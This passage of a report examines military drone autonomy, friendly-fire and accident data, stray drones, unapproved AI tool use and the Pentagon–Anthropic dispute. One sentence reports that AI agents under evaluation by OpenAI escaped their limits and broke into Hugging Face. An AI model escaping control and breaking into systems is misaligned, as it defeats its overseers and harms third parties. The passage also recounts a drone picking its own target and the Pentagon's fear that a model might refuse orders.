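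CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield in March 2025, but that may be changing. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026, with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. She also reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, which would make them fully autonomous weapon systems. It is unclear whether the drones that hit Kyiv chose their own targets. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

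### Why a higher hit rate is not a safety record

The best-known estimate of the benefits of autonomous navigation comes from CSIS, which estimated that it raised the share of drones that successfully engage their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. CSIS based this on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and with companies that had a product to sell. Several interviewees agreed on the figure, but it does not come from a trial that compared similar missions.

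Kirichenko (2025) gives a higher success rate without final guidance, 30–50 percent, and a similar rate with it, about 80 percent. The two estimates may describe pilots of different skill, because CSIS reports that highly skilled operators reach 30–50 percent without help. If so, final guidance roughly doubles a good pilot's success rate and helps a poor pilot much more.

Both estimates measure effectiveness, so an accurate hit on a wrongly chosen target counts as a success, as it does with precision bombs. Precision is also still low, since operators expect a hit within a "reasonable" radius rather than on an exact point.

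A hypothetical example shows how guidance could affect safety in opposite directions. Suppose 15 percent of drones reach the chosen target without guidance and 75 percent with it, and pilots mistakenly choose a friendly or civilian vehicle 2 percent of the time in either case.

| | 500 drones without guidance | 100 drones with guidance | 500 drones with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the chosen target | 75 | 75 | 375 |
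| Hit a mistaken target | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Fail to reach the target | 425 | 25 | 125 |

If the army uses guidance to hit the same number of targets with fewer drones, the number of mistaken hits stays the same and far fewer armed drones land away from their targets. If it launches as many drones as before, mistaken hits rise fivefold. Guidance could also change how carefully pilots choose targets, which neither estimate accounts for.

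### Drones lost to their own side

The most detailed public record of drone failures comes from Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its flights. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. About 3 percent failed because Ukrainian jammers came on without warning, and at least another 3 percent failed because of interference from other drones, friendly or hostile.

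According to Jajcay, as many as a dozen teams might compete for a handful of frequencies, and if two drones flew on the same one, usually at least one crashed. Jammer operators normally warned drone teams before jamming. But infantry and vehicle crews also carried small jammers, and they often switched them on when they heard a drone, without checking whose it was.

Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, Brovdi's predecessor, told CSIS that friendly jamming frequently interfered with Ukrainian drones. A Ukrainian operator quoted by Sandboxx said that jamming Russia's Zala drones also jammed Ukraine's Shark reconnaissance drones, because both used the same frequencies. Some jammer crews avoid this by leaving certain frequencies free when nearby drone pilots ask, according to Euromaidan Press (2025).

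Better coordination would therefore have prevented some losses, which supports the capacity explanation. Different equipment could have prevented them too. A drone on a fiber-optic cable uses no radio link and cannot be jammed, although the cable can snag or break. Jajcay blames cheap radios for the crowding, and says commanders sometimes insisted on flights when enemy jammers were almost certainly on. The evidence from his one team therefore supports poor coordination, poor technology and commanders' choices as causes of the losses.

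The figures for Russia are less reliable. Vladyslav Voloshyn, a Ukrainian military spokesman, said intercepted messages showed that Russian troops shot down one in six of their own drones and lost nearly one in four to technical faults, according to Censor.NET's *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"*. The claim comes from Russia's opponent, and it is unclear whether "one in six" refers to drones launched or drones lost. The analyst Samuel Bendett claimed earlier that Russian jamming disabled about half of Russia's own drones because operators and jammer crews did not coordinate (Ukranews' *Every second russian drone falls due to action of "friendly" EW systems*). None of these figures can show which army is more careful, because they cover different periods and count different things.

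### Handling accidents, stray drones and training

Much less is known about accidents that injure a drone's own crew. Jajcay found that a quarter of his team's drones had a fault that prevented takeoff, which the crew usually discovered while preparing for launch. In about 10 percent of sorties, the drone hit its target but the warhead did not explode. Crews were evidently handling unreliable drones close to explosives and leaving live warheads on the ground, but Jajcay does not report how often anyone was hurt.

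Stray drones attract more attention because they can land in other countries. In March 2022 a Soviet-made Tu-141 crossed Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, Croatia, without injuring anyone. Neither Russia nor Ukraine accepted responsibility. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate, while Belarus said that jamming had sent some of the drones off course. Researchers cannot decide whether to count the incident as an accident without knowing which account is true.

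Training varied widely. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, according to Steckler, and the basic course lasts about five weeks. But most of the pilots Jajcay met had skipped it and learned on the job. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. That is probably too little time to learn to tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones on a poor video feed. Final guidance makes flying easier, but operators must still make that judgment, and they may now have less practice.

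### Why no accident rate can be computed

Ukraine's General Staff counted more than 304,000 drone missions and about 81,500 targets hit or destroyed in a single month, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. The published totals do not include the number of accidents, so they cannot be used to calculate an accident rate.

Jajcay's numbers cannot reliably fill the gap. If Ukrainian jamming caused 3 percent of all those missions to fail, it would have brought down about 9,000 drones in the month. But the total includes reconnaissance flights and flights in quiet sectors, and his team served in one of the most heavily contested sectors. He also does not say how many sorties he counted. If he counted 100, the true rate could still be anywhere from under 1 percent to more than 8 percent because of chance. There is no comparable figure for friendly fire against people, handling accidents or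 strays.

### Feedback as capacity, or tolerance of accidents

On one reading of the war, quick feedback from users is itself organizational capacity. The definition of organizational capacity concerns the ability to change, and Ukraine has changed its job specialties, command structure, purchasing and radios within a few years. An inspector who counted manuals and test staff in 2022 would have missed most of this ability. Ding's argument for involving users early is consistent with this reading.

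Alternatively, a war of survival may make accidents acceptable and leave them unrecorded. When Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the risk that new technology would fail at the front, the soldier said they did not care: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." An army that loses thousands of drones to the enemy has little reason to investigate one that fell on its own trench. Danger also forced leaders to accept some changes they had resisted, so the speed of change may reflect pressure more than any quality the army had beforehand.

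The soldier's rule works for common faults. A team whose drones fail to take off a quarter of the time will notice on the first morning. But if a guidance module steers into the wrong vehicle once in 1,000 flights, a team that flies five times a day would see this about once in 200 days, and might blame the pilot. Across 304,000 missions a month, it would happen about 300 times, easily enough to find the fault if teams report it to a common office. Brovdi's reporting system could collect those reports, but only if it records mistakes as well as hits. The points that units spend through Brave1 reward hits, so they give units no incentive to report anything else.

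Both readings are probably right about different things. The feedback is real capacity, and it has clearly made drones more effective, but there is no comparable evidence that it has made them safer. Ukraine could test whether it has by comparing brigades in the same sector. If those with the closest ties to manufacturers and jammer crews lost fewer drones to their own side per 1,000 flights, that would strongly support the capacity explanation. If all brigades lost about the same share, tolerance of accidents would explain more of what happened.

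### What forces at peace can copy

Frequency coordination and testing under jamming are the easiest lessons to transfer, because units can practice both on a training range without an enemy. Before flying the V-BAT reconnaissance drone over Russian-held territory in 2024, its maker and Ukrainian forces tested it on a range with seven powerful jammers running at once. The American Switchblade had no such preparation, and Steckler attributes its poor performance in Ukraine partly to limited initial testing.

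Ukraine's two-week approval of drones is harder to copy. Ukraine can discard a bad drone after a few flights because it is cheap, a person usually still chooses the target, and a replacement is on the way. In peacetime, there is no enemy to expose a drone's faults. The method also works poorly for complex machines, even in war. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently, and had crashes linked to pilot error during that time.

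Molloy urges Australia and NATO countries to adopt Ukraine's rapid cycle of innovation, but some experts doubt that other armies should copy Ukraine's reliance on drones. Justin Bronk of RUSI has warned that too much reliance on drones would suit Russia, which he says has the best counter-drone defenses in the world, according to Forces News. Jajcay would advise NATO armies not to buy FPV drones for now, since mortars could have done most of his team's work more cheaply. An army that follows his advice will also have fewer drone accidents, whatever its organizational capacity.

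## Recorded cases of misuse and loss of control

Armed forces publish much less about misuse and loss of control than about accidents. If a drone stops responding to its crew for ten minutes and then lands safely, the only record may be a line in a log, and people who deliberately break the rules have a reason to hide it. Only a handful of cases are public, which is too few to calculate a rate but enough to compare their causes.

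### Faulty machines

On October 12, 2007, a twin-barreled 35-millimeter anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 others at the army's training center at Lohatla. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 meters apart, firing at targets on the ground. The gun at the eastern end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. It then swung left and fired along the line, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007).

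The gun was not operating autonomously because its crew had set it to manual mode, in which soldiers aim the gun and clamp the barrel to stop it moving sideways. A military board of inquiry found that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, according to Semono's *Lekota* (2008). A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

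Better maintenance might have prevented the burst. It lasted two seconds at most, so even better-trained gunners could not have stopped it. If ten of the 48 guns had sheared pins before the accident, an inspector who checked eight guns at random would have had about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one sheared pin. But the army may not have known to check the pins, because the manufacturer had supplied no information on maintaining or correcting them.

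The board and the police found no human negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defense technology company, disagreed, saying that the gun apparently lacked the end-stops that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc (Engelbrecht, 2008, *Software acquitted*). If he was right, a simple check before firing would have saved the soldiers. An opposition party later demanded that the government release the full inquiry report (Politicsweb, *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*).

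The second case involved an early version of the US Navy's uncrewed Fire Scout helicopter. On August 2, 2010, its operators in Maryland lost contact with it about 75 minutes into a test flight. The helicopter should have returned to base, but it flew 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around Washington. It came within about 40 miles of the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

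*ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (The Register, 2010) reports that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its routine for a lost link, and the software then abandoned the routine. The operators were not at fault, since they could hardly have known that the timing of a command mattered. Their procedures limited the danger. They switched to a second ground station, regained control and landed the helicopter safely, while the Navy kept the civilian aviation authorities informed.

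The Navy then restricted flights and corrected the software. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the fleet had flown just over 1,000 hours since December 2006. One loss of control in 1,000 hours equals 100 per 100,000 hours, but because this rate is based on a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 560.

Software also caused the crash of a YFQ-42, a prototype combat drone, in April 2026. The president of its manufacturer blamed a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The fault appeared during testing, as with the Navy's drone boat that accelerated under tow in 2025.

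### Armed drones that flew into other countries

The best-documented recent losses of control involve Ukrainian drones on their way to attack Russia. Finnish police and border guards investigated four that came down in Finland in March and April 2026, all carrying explosives. They concluded that strong jamming of satellite navigation, combined with the weather, had pushed the drones off course (Lehto, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and the prosecutor found no grounds for criminal charges.

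A drone that can no longer determine its position cannot correct for wind drift. If it holds the same heading for an hour in a crosswind of 10 meters per second, it ends up 36 kilometers off course. Some Ukrainian drones match camera images to stored maps, but this probably helps little over open water such as the Gulf of Finland.

Planners could reduce the risk of drones straying across the border by keeping routes farther from it. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flew drones close to the Baltic states because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory (*Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank*, 2026). Ukraine denied this and accused Russia of deliberately diverting the drones. If the source is right, some of the incursions resulted partly from a choice to accept risk to neighbors, and more training would not have prevented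 them.

On May 7, stray Ukrainian drones hit an oil depot in Rēzekne, Latvia, whose tanks were empty. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian forces' center for uncrewed systems, noted that two drones had struck the same point. He suggested that their software may have been searching for oil tanks and found Latvian ones that resembled those in Russia, according to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026).

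This is unconfirmed. False navigation signals could also have shifted both drones by the same distance, although hitting a tank would then have been a coincidence. If Kairišs is right, a map boundary in the software would not have been a reliable safeguard, because the software would have checked the boundary against a false position. A better rule would be to block the search for targets until the drone has confirmed its position without satellites.

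Such incidents are a small share of all flights. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung notes that Ukraine had launched hundreds of long-range drones toward northwestern Russia and that relatively few had strayed. Investigators cannot always determine what happened. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that in October, Estonian prosecutors closed their inquiry into a drone that had hit a power plant's chimney, because too little of the drone survived to establish its origin.

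### A drone with no link and a drone that never flew

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, missed the propane tanks and killed three people sheltering nearby. Ukrainian investigators found a small commercial computer in the wreckage but no antenna. They concluded that the drone had chosen its own target, according to Staples's *The AI drone that killed on its own* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times.

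The drone may not have malfunctioned, since it was apparently attacking the kind of target its makers had trained it to recognize. But even a well-trained crew could not have called it off after launch, because its makers had built it without a link to its operators. Of the rival explanations, a decision by leaders fits this case best.

The best-known story of a drone turning on its operator is hypothetical. In 2023, reports spread that an AI-controlled drone had killed its handler in a US Air Force simulation. Demarest's *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes an Air Force spokesperson as saying that no such simulation had taken place and that an officer had been describing a "hypothetical thought experiment". A thought experiment can identify a danger worth testing for, but it cannot show how often that danger occurs.

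Technical expertise alone does not ensure that an organization can control its AI systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their intended limits and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Commercial AI tools used without approval

Misuse can happen in routine work as well as in an unlawful attack. Suppose an intelligence officer has to summarize 200 reports by morning, and the approved software is slow. The officer pastes the reports into a public chatbot and copies the answer into a briefing. The company that runs the chatbot may now hold sensitive information, and the commander does not know that an untested program influenced the plan. If the rules forbid this, it is misuse, even though the officer meant well.

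In *AI on the Frontline* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps calls the adoption of tools outside official channels "shadow" use. She names no unit that has used an unapproved AI model, so her examples involve earlier technology. American soldiers began using commercial GPS receivers in the 1990s before the military had standard training for them. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated operations on WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. In September 2024, Ukraine banned Telegram on government devices, partly out of fear that Russia could use it to track movements.

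Low capacity probably encourages this kind of misuse. Security approval for software on an American military network can take more than a year, so soldiers who need a tool now have a strong incentive to bypass the process. Kreps sensibly recommends giving them secure, approved tools for common tasks and having units report any unapproved use that continues. Few people will report it if they expect punishment, so the anonymous reporting that worked for Navy pilots in the 1950s might help.

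The senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 cover weapons, so they would not catch the officer's chatbot, but records could. Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation include a record of the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence. An unapproved tool would not produce such a record, so an auditor could look for recommendations that lack one. If 2 percent of a unit's summaries came from an unapproved tool, an auditor would need to trace about 150 randomly chosen summaries to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did.

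This works only if auditors can tell which documents should have a record, because an officer can present a chatbot's summary as their own work. Network logs would show visits to public AI services from military computers but not from private phones, so auditors would also need interviews and spot checks.

Kreps also suggests that immediate action could be allowed on high-confidence identifications, with human review for less certain ones. That would be unsafe unless independent tests had shown how often the software is wrong when it reports high confidence.

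### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Whether a use of AI is misuse depends on who sets the rules, and the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagree about who should. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, and the talks failed, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

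In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work. Anthropic argued in court that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Defense Department's authority.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon relied on two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk, and the results differ. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

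On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national-security functions, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

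Anthropic's and the Pentagon's positions would lead to different counts of misuse. If a unit used Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon that had passed every Pentagon review, that would be misuse under the terms Anthropic wanted but authorized use under the Pentagon's, although the danger to bystanders would be the same. Anyone comparing misuse between forces or over time therefore needs to check whether the conduct differed or only the rules did.

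A supplier's limits can restrain a force from outside its chain of command, but the supplier will struggle to enforce them if it cannot see how the force uses its model on classified networks. The force can also buy from a competitor that sets fewer conditions. As Katsas described it, the Pentagon fears that if a military depends on software its supplier can alter, the software might refuse an order during a war.

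### Capacity and restraint

Restraint is a force's willingness to limit what it does with a weapon, even when the weapon works well. Organizational capacity can support restraint by preventing unauthorized use, because trained supervisors and good records make violations harder to hide. But if the policy itself is unlawful or reckless, the same capacity helps the force carry it out.

Better training and organization can lead a force to break its own rules less often but do far more harm. Suppose a force carries out 10 unauthorized strikes a month and 100 under a reckless policy that its leaders have approved. Better training and organization cut the unauthorized strikes to 2 but also let the force carry out 300 approved strikes. The reported use of Lavender raises the same concern.

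Capacity and restraint therefore need separate measures. Training hours and test staff are evidence of capacity. For restraint, researchers could examine how many civilian deaths the rules allow, whether lawyers can stop a strike, and what happens to officers who refuse one. The number of human approvals would be a poor measure, because the person approving may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation, as Mysyshyn argued at the hearing Oliverio covered.

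Trainers could test both in an exercise by adding a hospital to a list of proposed targets, recording whether the staff approved the strike, and then asking whether they had recognized the building.

| | Staff recognized the hospital | Staff did not recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the strike | Evidence of both capacity and restraint | General caution or luck |
| Approved the strike | Lack of restraint | Lack of capacity |

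The exercise would probably make a force look more restrained than it is. Staff who suspect a test will be more careful, and they are under little pressure to approve targets, as in the laboratory experiments.
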